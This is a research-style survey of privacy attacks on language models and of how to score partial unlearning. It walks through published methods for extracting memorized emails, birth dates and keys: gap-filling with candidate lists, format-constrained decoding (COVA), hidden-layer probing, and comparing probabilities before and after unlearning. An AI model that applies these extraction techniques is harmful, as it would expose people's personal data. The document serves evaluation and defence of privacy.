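The owner of a leaked key can have the issuer revoke it instead of relying on unlearning. Revocation makes every copy useless, both in the language model and in places unlearning can't reach, such as other websites and other companies' models. Chu and colleagues built CodeEraser, a tool that makes a model forget sensitive segments of code, such as keys, while preserving the code around them. On a model with 7 billion weights, it reduced memorization of the targeted samples by 93.89%, taking an average of 47 seconds per sample. That may be worthwhile for personal details in the code, but it is unnecessary for a key that has already been revoked.

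Banks can likewise replace a payment card. People can change their email address or phone number, but they have to tell everyone who uses the old one, which may still identify them in other records.

A social security number is much harder to replace. The Social Security Administration's *Identity Theft and Your Social Security Number* explains that victims may get a new number if someone is still misusing the old one after they have done everything possible to fix the problem. A lost or stolen card isn't enough without evidence of misuse. A new number doesn't guarantee a fresh start, because tax authorities, banks and credit agencies still have records under the old one. If those records aren't linked to the new number, the person may have no credit history, which can make it harder to borrow.

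Nobody can replace a date of birth, and it is easy to guess. The day and month have only 366 possible values, so even perfect suppression would leave at most 8.5 bits of uncertainty if the guesser knew the year. Acquisti and Gross estimated in 2009 that at least 10 million US residents had revealed their birthday on their online profiles or made it possible to work out. If a model no longer produces someone's older social security number but still gives their date and state of birth, it may help an attacker guess the number.

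## Published attacks that combine a model with format rules

Huang and colleagues' simple rule for building email addresses usually did better than a language model whose training data included those addresses. An attacker can also combine the two, using format rules to narrow down the candidates and the model to choose among them. Researchers have tested such attacks on models that had learned personal details and hadn't undergone unlearning. The results show how much combining them helps, and how easily a good guess can be mistaken for a leak.

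### Filling gaps in censored text

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on court judgments, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. Their attacker had a passage from the training data with a personal detail blanked out. The attack collected possible details from the model, put each one into the gap and kept whichever made the whole passage most probable. It could therefore use clues on both sides of the gap, although GPT-2 writes only from left to right. (A beam search on a model trained with the goldfish loss benefits from later text in a similar way.)

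In an easier version, the attacker had a list of candidates that included the right one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attack's top answer was correct for a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. The first row covers only people's names.

| What the attacker has | Court judgments | Enron emails | Healthcare reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text around the gap | 18.27 | 12.68 | 1.69 |
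| The text and 500 candidates | 51.03 | 34.14 | 15.55 |
| The text and 100 candidates | 70.11 | 50.50 | 28.31 |

Picking at random from 100 candidates would be right about 1% of the time. Without a list of candidates, the attack often failed because the model never produced the right name. On the Enron emails, when the model did produce it, the attack chose it about 70% of the time. Someone who knows how a company forms its addresses can write the list without the model, so the attack could pick out the right address even if the model has only weakly memorized it.

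On the court judgments, blanking out the personal details before training reduced the attack's success rate with 100 candidates from 70% to 1%, no better than chance. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, reduced it to 8%.

In *R.R* ("Recollect and Rank"), Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed both steps of the attack. They had the model repeat the censored text with the gaps filled in, so its suggestions could draw on the text after each gap. They then ranked the suggestions partly by how much more probable each had become during fine-tuning, because a detail that gained a lot probably came from the private data. On the Enron emails, their top answer from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was right 33.31% of the time, compared with 19.14% for Lukas and colleagues' method.

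The comparison with the original model contributed very little to this. Ranking by the fine-tuned model alone scored 32.95%, and simply subtracting the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's lowered the result to 27.24%. Details that were already probable under the original model are often correct, so penalizing them loses some right answers. Meng and colleagues suspect this is why their attack did better on places than on people's names, since big cities such as New York and Los Angeles come up often and are easy to guess. They count such guesses as successes in their accuracy scores. They didn't test the attack against any defences.

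### Searching for complete, valid answers

Furukawa and Oprea studied a harder task, in which the attacker may have only the person's name. They wanted personal details that no model could have seen before, which ruled out the Enron emails, so they took medical and legal questions from Reddit and used a language model to extend each one into a longer conversation. In the added parts, an invented user asks for help with something like an email to a doctor, and the assistant's reply includes the user's personal details. Each invented user appears in two or three conversations on average. The email addresses are plausible for the users' names, but few are just the first and last name, and many contain extra digits and letters.

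The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, on these conversations and tried to recover dates of birth, email addresses and home cities. Ordinary beam search keeps only the most probable beginnings of an answer, which can rule out the most probable complete answer. Suppose someone was born on 31 December and the model has written "12/". The next digit is more likely to be a 1 than a 3, because ten dates in December start with a 1 and only two start with a 3. The search may therefore drop "12/3", even if 12/31 is the most probable complete date. The researchers' search method, COVA (coverage-aware decoding), keeps more of the unlikely beginnings until it can compare complete answers.

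COVA also uses format rules to discard a partial answer as soon as it can no longer become a valid date or email address, and to recognize when an answer is complete. This avoids making guesses that couldn't be right.

Finally, COVA corrects for answers that the model would give about anyone, such as a birth date of 1 January. It compares each candidate's probability with its probability when the question doesn't mention the person. With invented figures, the correction works like this:

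| Candidate date of birth | Probability for David Lewis | Probability with nobody named | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| 14 March 1983 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 10 |

1 January ranks first by probability alone, but 14 March ranks first by the ratio because David's name makes that date ten times as likely. The researchers applied this correction to dates and cities but not to email addresses. An address depends so much on its owner's name that the model's answer to a question without a name is not a useful comparison.

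### What a name is enough to find

The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 candidates when the attacker had only the name, in per cent, for the model trained on medical conversations:

| | Repeated sampling | Beam search | COVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 4.03 | 10.07 | 15.85 |
| City | 8.60 | 6.85 | 15.74 |
| Date of birth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

COVA's advantage over beam search on email addresses depends on the number of guesses allowed. With five candidates, COVA's more elaborate search found 4.64% of the addresses, barely more than beam search's 4.03%. With 25 candidates, COVA found 14.10% and beam search 9.98%. Doubling the list to 50 added less than two percentage points to COVA's score, perhaps because the model hadn't memorized some of the letters and digits in the remaining addresses.

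COVA found dates of birth about as often as random guessing would. Sixty years contain roughly 21,900 dates, so 50 picked at random would include the right one 0.23% of the time. On the legal conversations, COVA found 0.39% of the dates and 14.88% of the email addresses. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the medical conversations, it found 0.10% of the dates and 19.79% of the email addresses.

When Furukawa and Oprea put eight other people's names and addresses from the Enron emails in the prompt, COVA's success on email addresses fell from 15.85% to 7.97%. Examples had helped Huang and colleagues' rule, but those came from the same domain as the target. The Enron examples probably led the model to guess formats that the invented users' addresses didn't have.

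### More knowledge about the person

In another set of tests, the attacker had 100 candidates per person and varying amounts of background knowledge. The researchers ran the same attack on the model before and after fine-tuning. The original model had never seen the invented users, so its successes can only be guesses. These are the percentages for the medical conversations:

| What the attacker knows besides the name | Email, original model | Email, fine-tuned | Date of birth, original model | Date of birth, fine-tuned |
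|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.30 | 14.73 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| The general style of the training data | 8.33 | 18.52 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| A summary of the person's symptoms | 6.60 | 17.26 | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| Demographic details, including age | 10.77 | 20.37 | 0.28 | 7.08 |
| The training record with the details removed | 7.39 | 18.55 | 0.28 | 3.82 |

Knowing the general style of the conversations helped an attacker find email addresses about as much as having the actual record. An attacker who imitated a typical medical conversation, with no true facts about the patient, found 18.52% of the addresses, while one who had the redacted text found 18.55%. Withholding the original documents from an attacker may therefore not protect the addresses much.

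The original model found 5.30% of the addresses from the name alone, so guessing could account for more than a third of the name-only attacker's success rate. Demographic details raised the fine-tuned model's success rate by more than five points and the original model's by about as much. Fine-tuning improved the success rate by 9.43 points with only the name and by 9.60 points with the demographic details. The details therefore seem to have improved the guesses without extracting more of what the model had memorized.

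Recovery of dates of birth depended more on what the attacker knew. Given the redacted record, the fine-tuned model produced 3.82% of the dates, about seven times as many as when given only the name. This suggests that some memorized dates come back only when the prompt resembles the original text. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights revealed nearly twice as many dates as the one with 7 billion.

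The highest figure for dates, 7.08%, probably comes more from inferring birth years from ages than from memorization. Furukawa and Oprea explain that the model learned from the medical conversations how ages relate to birth years, but anyone can do that calculation without the model. If a person's age and the date of the conversation narrow the birth date down to one year, 100 guesses will include it 27% of the time. With three possible years, the success rate would be 9%, still better than the model's. On the legal conversations, the model didn't learn the relation, and the same attack found no dates.

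The researchers also tried the reverse, finding a person's name from a description. On the medical data, using demographic details put the right name among 100 candidates 2.41% of the time, compared with 1.58% for the original model. An attacker who starts with a name has a much easier task than one who has to find it. This puts email addresses at risk, because the name usually appears next to the address.

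### When a correct answer is only a guess

Furukawa and Oprea left New York and Los Angeles out of the results for cities. The original model output those names in response to nearly every prompt, so its answers would have been correct for anyone who lived there. Counting them would have overstated how much the fine-tuned model leaked.

For less obvious answers, they subtract the original model's success rate from the fine-tuned model's. Lukas and colleagues had used a stricter version of this idea, discarding every case that the model got right before fine-tuning. For example, a censored email might hide someone's name but mention a website named after them, which would let any model fill in the name. Discarding these cases avoids counting guesses as leaks, but Lukas and colleagues point out that it can also hide real leaks, such as when a private document reveals something about a person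 with a famous name that the original model could have guessed anyway.

Subtraction also has weaknesses. Fine-tuning teaches a model general patterns as well as individual facts, such as how ages relate to birth years or how the addresses in the data tend to look, and the difference between the two models includes both. To separate them, researchers would need a model fine-tuned on similar conversations with other users. A poor baseline can also exaggerate a leak. When Furukawa and Oprea gave only a name to a version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions, the original model sometimes failed to produce enough valid cities. This made its success rate unusually low, so the improvement from fine-tuning looked larger than it should have.

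A right answer is useful to an attacker whether it was memorized or guessed, so a correction that helps measure leaks can make an attack less accurate. Furukawa and Oprea tested one such correction, which re-ranked COVA's candidates by how much fine-tuning had raised their probability. For dates of birth, the share of right answers among the first ten candidates rose from 0.09% to 0.33%. For email addresses, it fell from 10.62% to 6.47%, because the correction penalized correct addresses that were easy to guess from the name.

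Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured the role of guessing more directly. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public collection of web text, and tested three models trained on it, the largest with 13 billion weights. For each secret, they calculated how much of it already appeared in the prompt:

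overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared with the prompt / length of the secret

For email addresses, they calculate the overlap with the prompt separately for the username and the domain, ignoring capitals and punctuation, then average the two, weighted by length. If the prompt contains the name David Lewis, the username david.lewis has an overlap of 1.

Given the 100 tokens before each address in the training data, the largest model wrote 527 addresses correctly, or 1.08%. The correct addresses had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. Phone numbers showed the same pattern. Many of the 118 that the model got right followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the prompt contained only a name and a request for the address, the models succeeded in at most about 0.06% of attempts. Around 80%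 of those successes were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the owner's name in an obvious way.

The strongest evidence comes from about 17,000 further samples whose email addresses weren't in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the largest model got these right almost as often as it did addresses from its training data. So when an address closely follows its owner's name, a correct answer is very weak evidence that the model has seen the address before.

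Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how much personal information models memorize. Their results support this for ordinary addresses on the web, but models do memorize some less predictable addresses, such as the 42 that fitted none of Huang and colleagues' patterns. The overlap measure also misses some easy guesses because it counts only a single unbroken run of characters. The username lewis.david scores only 0.5, even though every letter comes from the owner's name. Luo and colleagues didn't test attackers who can look inside the model.

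They also criticize methods that edit models to remove "leaked" details without checking whether the model had memorized them. This concern applies to the test of REVS, because some of the 205 addresses that Llama-3-8B reproduced may have been guesses. Suppressing two tokens of such an address would give the method a good score without making its owner safer.

### Removing details before training

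Furukawa and Oprea also tested *scrubbing*, which replaces personal details in the training data with placeholders. They used Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that finds such details automatically. It found every email address and 99% of the phone numbers, because these have a regular format. It masked only 62% of the locations and sometimes mislabelled street addresses as people's names. It caught every date, but it also masked so many other numbers, such as medication doses and postcodes, that only 13% of what it labelled as dates or times was correct.

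These errors affected the resulting models. Scrubbing changed general measures of quality only slightly (perplexity on the medical data rose from 2.37 to 2.47), but only 64.3% of the medical replies and 84.8% of the legal ones were free of leftover placeholders. Scrubbing seems a better tradeoff for email addresses alone, since the tool rarely makes mistakes with them.

Scrubbing every token of an address before training prevents the model from learning it, but a guesser can still find it. The original Qwen model, which had never seen the invented users' addresses, found about one in 19 of them from the name alone, with 100 candidates. Scrubbing can't help once a model has memorized an address.

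### No published test on partly suppressed secrets

All of these attacks targeted models that had not unlearned anything. A short search of research papers up to December 2026 found no published test of suppressed-token unlearning against a guesser that knows the secret's format. The attacks' success rates may therefore not hold for a model edited with REVS or Proactive Privacy Amnesia.

COVA would probably do badly against REVS. It considers at most a few dozen tokens at each step, so it would never try "wis" if the edit pushed that token down to rank 5,000. Its format rules wouldn't help, because they only rule out candidates. A failed COVA attack on lewis.david@email.com would therefore be weak evidence that the address is safe.

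The closest published test is in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), which examines exact unlearning rather than the suppression of a few tokens. The attacker has saved the model's probabilities from before the unlearning and compares them with the new ones. A token that has become much less probable is likely to belong to the deleted text. To avoid irrelevant tokens, the attacker considers only those to which the old model gave a fairly high probability. In some cases, this attack doubled the success rate of existing extraction methods. Even a perfect deletion can therefore help someone who kept the old probabilities. With a downloadable model such as Llama-3-8B, the attacker may not need the comparison, because copies of the unedited model remain in circulation.

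Other tests of unlearned models measure different things. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests whether an attacker can tell unlearned text from text the model never trained on, which doesn't require filling in a missing piece. Rupa and Andy retrained their edited models on the secret itself, which an attacker could do only if they already had it, and found that it came back within one to three steps.

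Researchers are still developing methods that suppress only part of a secret. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) targets only the first tokens of each sensitive passage, to stop the model from starting to recite it. In an email address, those tokens are often the beginning of the owner's name, which a guesser could put in the prompt. That might be enough to make the model produce the rest, as it sometimes was when Kuo and colleagues put the suppressed token of a phone number in the prompt.

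## How to score partial erasure

Every unlearning score assumes a particular attacker, and a good score shows only that this attacker would fail. If researchers ask an edited model once for David Lewis's email address and get a wrong one, they have shown that an attacker who asks once and believes the answer would fail. An attacker who tries 20 candidates, or who knows how David's employer forms its addresses, may still succeed.

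### One guess, or one token

The simplest score is exact match, which counts a secret as forgotten if the model no longer writes all of it. With greedy decoding, this tests a single guess. Ashuach and colleagues use the stricter Efficacy@100, which gives an address a full score only if at least one suppressed token is not among the model's 100 most probable tokens.

This rules out an attacker who takes candidates from the top of the edited model's list and knows nothing else about the missing token. It is a poor test when the token is a group of three digits. Only 1,000 such groups exist, so a guesser who knows the format can ignore the other 127,256 tokens in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary. They will find the right group within 1,000 guesses, and after about 500 on average, wherever the model ranks it. The score is 1 whether the token is at rank 101 or 100,000. REVS's best result, 98.88, is for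 invented social security numbers, which are made of digits. If two three-digit groups are missing, a guesser could still find them in at most a million guesses despite that score.

Taking the higher of the two tokens' scores can also score a secret as better erased when it is easier to guess. If both suppressed tokens are at rank 50 and neither helps to predict the other, the address scores 0.5, but the guesser has to try at least 2,500 pairs to reach the right one. If one token is at rank 101 and the model is certain of the other, the address scores 1, but the guesser finds it after 101 guesses.

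In their tests of the hidden layers, Ashuach and colleagues count the 100 lowest-ranked tokens as candidates along with the 100 highest, because a very low rank can also be a clue. But the main weakness of Efficacy@100 is that it uses only the edited model's ranking, so it doesn't account for an attacker who works out "wis" from David's surname.

### A short list of candidates

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, count a deletion as failed if the right answer is among B candidates that an attacker obtains from the model. They give three reasons for allowing more than one:

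- The attacker may be able to check B answers, as with password attempts.
- The attacker may act on all of them without knowing which is right, for example by harassing someone at several possible email addresses.
- The person who requested the deletion knows the answer, and would hardly be satisfied if the model reliably gave their work address in a short list.

Password research mostly deals with the first situation. The other two matter for addresses and phone numbers, because a short list can do harm even if nobody can check it.

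Patil and colleagues tested this on facts that GPT-J knew, such as which country a university is in. They edited the model to give a meaningless answer instead, then looked for the real one in its intermediate layers. They found it 38% of the time when allowed 20 candidate answers, and 18% of the time when allowed one. A defence that also flattens the predictions at the intermediate layers cut the 20-candidate rate to 2.4%. But when an attacker rephrased the question and sampled several answers, the defence only cut the 20-candidate rate from 29% to 28%.

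Teaching the model a false answer worked worst on these facts. The true answer was among 20 candidates taken from the hidden layers more than 99% of the time. On a second set of questions, however, the same editing method left only 21% to 45% of answers recoverable. Proactive Privacy Amnesia may have the same weakness because it implants false phone numbers, although it also makes part of the true number less probable.

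All the answers in these tests were single tokens, and none was personal. The tests also didn't measure how often someone with no memory of the answer would find it in 20 guesses. There are only about 200 countries, and a university's name often gives its country away, so some of the 38% may be guesswork.

### Sampling again and again

Another way to allow for persistence is to calculate how many times an attacker would have to ask. Let s be the probability that the model writes the whole secret in one attempt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that an attacker who wants to succeed with probability P needs n attempts, where

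n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − s)

If s is 1%, a 95% chance of success takes 299 attempts. Researchers can calculate s without sampling by running the model once over the true text. Sampling is also an inefficient way to guess, because the model repeats its wrong answers. A guesser who tried the same model's candidates from most to least likely would reach this secret within 100 tries.

Hayes and colleagues applied the formula to 10,000 excerpts from the Enron emails, giving each model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. For Pythia-2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the excerpts, while sampling could eventually reproduce 9.04%. For Pythia-12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. In one example, greedy decoding failed because a single token ranked second, but sampling produced the entire passage 16.2% of the time.

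The 9.04% is a ceiling because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. A passage with even one token outside the top 40 can never be generated this way. Any address that REVS edits successfully would therefore pass this test too. Like Efficacy@100, the test doesn't cover an attacker who gets the missing token from somewhere else.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of k sampled answers. They made a small Llama model forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then used another model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. These are some of the scores, where 1 would mean that every question leaked:

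| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| The researchers' own method, RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The second row is the baseline for the others. A model that had never seen the authors still "leaked" 0.622, because 128 attempts at a birthplace or a book's subject often include a right answer (and the judging model may grade leniently). Negative preference optimization's 0.745 is therefore much less alarming than it looks, since it is only about 0.12 above the baseline. RULE has the best score in the paper, but that score is far below the baseline. RULE has suppressed even answers that an ordinary model would give by luck, which can again be a clue.

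### When a near miss counts

Exact matching also ignores answers that are almost right. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the original:

P(near match) = Σ P(v | prompt), over every v with distance(v, secret) ≤ ε

One study counted a passage as extractable even if up to five of its 50 tokens were changed. There are far too many such continuations to check, and a reliable estimate of their total probability from random samples can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The study's beam search gives a lower limit on that probability with about as much computation as 20 samples. With OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the search found that 2.57% of sampled Wikipedia passages were extractable,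 compared with 1.42% when only exact copies counted. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages became extractable only under the looser rule, and 1,289 of those had no chance of being reproduced exactly. The differences were typically small, such as a space beside a dash.

The right tolerance, ε, for a secret depends on who checks it. A mail server won't deliver to an address with one wrong letter, so an edited model that outputs David's address with two wrong tokens has given a clue but hasn't revealed the address. If ε were 2, that output would count as a leak, and every well-executed REVS edit that left the other tokens intact would count as a failure. But for social security numbers, a test that required all nine digits would have understated the risk, because credit agencies have accepted enquiries with seven digits right.

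### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, built knowledge of the format into the score itself. They add a random secret to the training data, such as a sentence that ends in a nine-digit number. After training, they rank all the numbers that could have been in its place by the probability the model gives them. If R is the set of possible secrets,

exposure = lg |R| − lg rank

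With a billion possible numbers and the true one at rank 1,000, exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1,000) = 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. The formula comes from guessing entropy. An attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average without the model but 1,000 with the model's list, a reduction of 18.9 bits. Carlini and colleagues add one bit so that a secret in last place scores 0.

In one experiment, the planted number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Greedy decoding would have missed it, because the model gave the highest probability to a wrong first digit. Exposure can therefore reveal memorization that exact match misses.

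Exposure measures how much the model helps the guesser, not how hard the secret remains to guess. A three-digit group at rank 1 has an exposure of only 10 bits, about half the figure above, but the guesser gets it on the first try instead of the thousandth. Anyone reporting exposure for short secrets should give the rank too.

The formula also assumes that the secret is random. For an address built from a name, it would find a leak where there is none. Imagine a list of a billion possible addresses at David's company, with david.lewis in first place. Its exposure would be 29.9 bits, even in a model that had never seen it. The remedy is to subtract the exposure in a never-trained model. The size of the list then cancels out, which leaves

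lg (rank in the never-trained model / rank in the edited model)

If both models put david.lewis first, the result is 0 bits.

Exposure also depends on which candidates the secret is ranked against. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, ranks a personal detail among all the values of that kind in its own dataset. If the dataset had 50 different postcodes, exposure couldn't exceed 5.6 bits, however thoroughly the model had memorized one of them. A random secret that the model has never seen has a median exposure of 1 bit, so a method that always achieves 0 has suppressed the secrets too far. Yet the same paper treats the lowest possible rank as the best outcome, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies exposure to models that predict people's movements, equates a score of 0 with no memorization.

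Researchers can estimate exposure from a random sample instead of ranking all billion candidates. They count how many sampled candidates are at least as probable under the model as the true secret. If one in 1,000 is, exposure is about 10 bits. For higher values, Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolate.

### Limits that hold for every attacker

All of these scores come from running particular attacks, so a better attack could change them. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle et al., 2022) defines a guarantee instead. It assumes the attacker knows every training record except the one containing the secret, and how probable each possible secret is. A training method is *(η, γ)-reconstruction robust* if no attack can reconstruct the secret to within an error of η with probability above γ. η would allow no errors in an access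 key, but might allow two wrong digits in a social security number.

The guarantee depends on a baseline, κ, which is the success rate of the best single guess that ignores the model. Balle and colleagues prove that if training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy), then

γ ≤ κ × e^ε

So the model can multiply the attacker's chance by at most e^ε. The value of that promise depends on how good the chance was to begin with:

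| What the attacker is missing | Best guess without the model | Limit with ε = 1 | Limit with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random characters of an Acme key | 1 in 14.8 million | 1 in 5.4 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Three random digits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 368 | None |
| A username with one 40% favourite | 40% | None | None |

"None" means that the formula gives a probability above 1. A tighter version exists for secrets with a known number N of possible values:

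γ ≤ N × κ × e^ε / (N + e^ε − 1)

For three random digits and ε = 8, this gives 75%, which is at least a limit, if not a comforting one.

The tighter formula comes from *quantitative information flow*, a field that studies how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) proposed measuring leakage by how much the output improves a single guess:

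leakage = lg (chance of a correct guess with the output / chance without it)

The first letter of David's username raised the chance of a correct guess from 40% to 60%, so it leaked 0.58 bits. Smith preferred this measure to Shannon entropy because of cases like these two programs, which each handle a random 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. The second always reveals nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the second leaks slightly more, 9 bits against 8.2. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can guess the secret more than an eighth of the time, while one who sees the second's has a one in 2⁵⁵ chance. An unlearning method that fails completely for one person in eight resembles the first program.

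Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues generalized the idea in *Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions* (2012). A *gain function* assigns a value to each guess for each possible secret. It can give full credit to any list of 100 candidates that includes the right one, or to any number with seven correct digits. The same definition then covers guess budgets, tolerance for errors, and the comparison between having the output and not having it.

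Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language model, because that would require the probability of every possible set of weights for every possible secret. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the forgotten data remains in a model's internal representations. Across several models and unlearning methods, the estimate rose and fell with the success of later attacks, so it is a useful warning sign, but it can't be converted into a number of guesses.

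### What a sound score would include

Each definition covers part of the problem:

| Score | What the attacker must find | Guesses | Uses the format | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whole secret | 1 | No | None |
| Efficacy@100 | The harder suppressed token | 100 | No | None |
| Patil and colleagues' test | A one-token answer | 20 | No | None |
| Probabilistic extraction | Whole secret | Any number of samples | No | Unseen text |
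| Exposure | Whole secret | Given by the rank | Yes | Random guessing |
| Reconstruction robustness | Whole secret, within a tolerance | 1 | Yes | Best guess without the model |
| Gain functions | Whatever the researcher specifies | Any | Yes | Best guess without the model |

Together, they support a way of reporting results that needs no new metric. Researchers would measure how often a guesser finds the whole secret within several stated budgets, such as one, ten, 100 and a million guesses. The guesser would have the edited model and know the format, the owner's name and the surviving tokens. Researchers would report each result beside the success rate of a guesser who knows the same things but whose model was never trained on the secret.

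Both figures matter because David Lewis is concerned with the total, but only the difference between the two can be attributed to the unlearning method.

Researchers can tell the guesser which tokens in the model's output are genuine, which is the cautious assumption, or leave the guesser to work it out. Both tests are fair, and reporting both would show how much of the protection comes from confusing the attacker. If a secret has a checksum, the test should also include a budget for offline guessing.

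Averages aren't enough. The following figures are invented, for three colleagues whose employer's domain is known:

| Username | Guesses without the model | Guesses with the edited model | Bits the model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| david.lewis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lewis.david | 7 | 2 | 1.8 |
| quokka.biscuit | 50 million | 40 | 20.3 |

All three addresses could score 1 on Efficacy@100. The first was never protected, and no unlearning method could change that. The third was very hard to guess until the model output most of it. In a test on 1,000 people, 20 cases like the third would raise the success rate within 100 guesses by only two percentage points.

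An overall score can miss a few people whose data was never deleted. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) reports a simulated deletion of 676 people in which 14 were secretly kept. The overall score didn't detect the violation and moved slightly in the wrong direction, because the other 98% diluted the effect of those 14. Ranking people individually put 13 of the 14 in the top 14 places and all of them in the top 15. *SoK* (2022), a survey of formal privacy tests, distinguishes tests for the worst case, tests that average over training examples, and tests for data with a particular pattern. Someone who asks for their own address to be erased needs a worst-case test.

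### How low is low enough?

After measuring a guesser's success rate, someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to whoever releases the model, since a company may tolerate a leaked stock phrase but not a leaked phone number. Balle and colleagues suggest agreeing on a rate with the people affected and experts in the field.

Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026), in *UnPII*, offer a way to rank kinds of data by the harm a leak would do. An organization rates each detail from 0 to 1 on seven factors:

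- how uniquely it identifies someone
- how sensitive it is
- how useful it is to an attacker
- how easily it links to other data
- how hard it is to change
- how widely it is exposed in normal use
- how serious the legal consequences of a leak would be

The index takes a weighted average of the seven ratings for each leaked detail, adds up the averages, and includes a small bonus for the number of details and factors:

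r = 0.025 × factors × details + sum of the weighted averages

risk index = tanh(r)

The last step maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula as printed multiplies the factors, but the researchers' description and results fit a weighted average. A single detail rated 0.8 on everything gets an index of 0.75, two such details get 0.96, and five or more get close to 1. Jeon and colleagues use the index to unlearn riskier data more forcefully, which improved accuracy by up to 11.8%.

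The index can't show whether erasure worked, because its value for a given detail is the same before and after unlearning, and none of its seven factors measures how hard the detail is to guess. It could help to set the target, for example a lower success rate for guessing a social security number than for guessing an access key, which is easier to replace.

### Objections

The never-trained baseline is expensive because it requires retraining the model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses a retrained model as the reference in its experiments but describes it as impractical for actual use. The paper instead proposes giving the data's owner, as evidence, the average drop in the log-probability of their data between the provider's original and edited models. For David's address, that drop would be large after REVS, which would prove that the provider had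 changed something but not that the address had become hard to guess. Anyone who had downloaded both models could also calculate the drop.

Some baselines take less compute. For a random key or a planted number, the baseline is simple arithmetic. For email addresses, Huang and colleagues' rule takes almost no compute and usually beat the language model. Researchers can also plant secrets in a small model and train a second one without them, or test the edited model on similar secrets that it never saw. Hayes and colleagues used the last approach. They counted a text as reproduced if it had at least a 10% chance of appearing in a large number of attempts. By that measure, Pythia-2.8B reproduced over 5% of the Enron excerpts but under 1% of emails from another collection. That collection was built for testing spam filters, so its emails may have been harder to predict for other reasons. Cooper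 and colleagues made a closer comparison by using Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data ended. The extraction rate for those articles was near zero.

Both guessers should have the same background knowledge, format rules and number of tries, because a weak baseline makes the leak look larger than it is.

Nobody knows the best possible guesser, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. Hayes and colleagues say this about their own results, which assume an attacker with little outside information. As with passwords, running several well-configured guessers brings the measured rate closer to the best achievable one.

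Differential privacy has the opposite problem, because its limits hold against every attacker but may be far above what any attacker can do. Balle and colleagues found that training with quite large values of ε still defeated their attack on image classifiers. They suggest that the images had too many unknown details for a modest hint to help. An email address has few unknown details, so a large ε is less reassuring there. The guarantee also applies to one training record at a time. If David's address appears on five web pages, the limit rises from κ × e^ε to κ × e^(5ε), which for ε = 1 means a factor of 148 instead of 2.7.

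An attack gives a lower bound on the risk and a proof gives an upper bound, so it makes sense to report both where both exist. Only the lower bound is available for REVS and Proactive Privacy Amnesia, because neither method comes with a value of ε and the models they edited were trained without differential privacy.

### The European test for anonymous models

European data protection rules don't apply to anonymous information, so regulators face a similar question. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed it for AI models trained on personal data. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data directly from it and the chance of obtaining the data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is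 reasonably likely to use.

The opinion's standard resembles the requirements above in some respects. The chance of recovering personal data must be insignificant for every person whose data went into training, so a good average isn't enough. "Means reasonably likely to be used" includes attacks that draw on outside information and, for a downloadable model, presumably reading the hidden layers. Under the opinion, developers should document tests against known attacks, including reconstruction. An Efficacy@100 score would be weak evidence because it leaves out most of what a reasonably determined person would try.

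But the opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant" or require comparison with a model that never trained on the data, so it is unclear how a regulator should treat a model that produces david.lewis for a David Lewis it has never read about.

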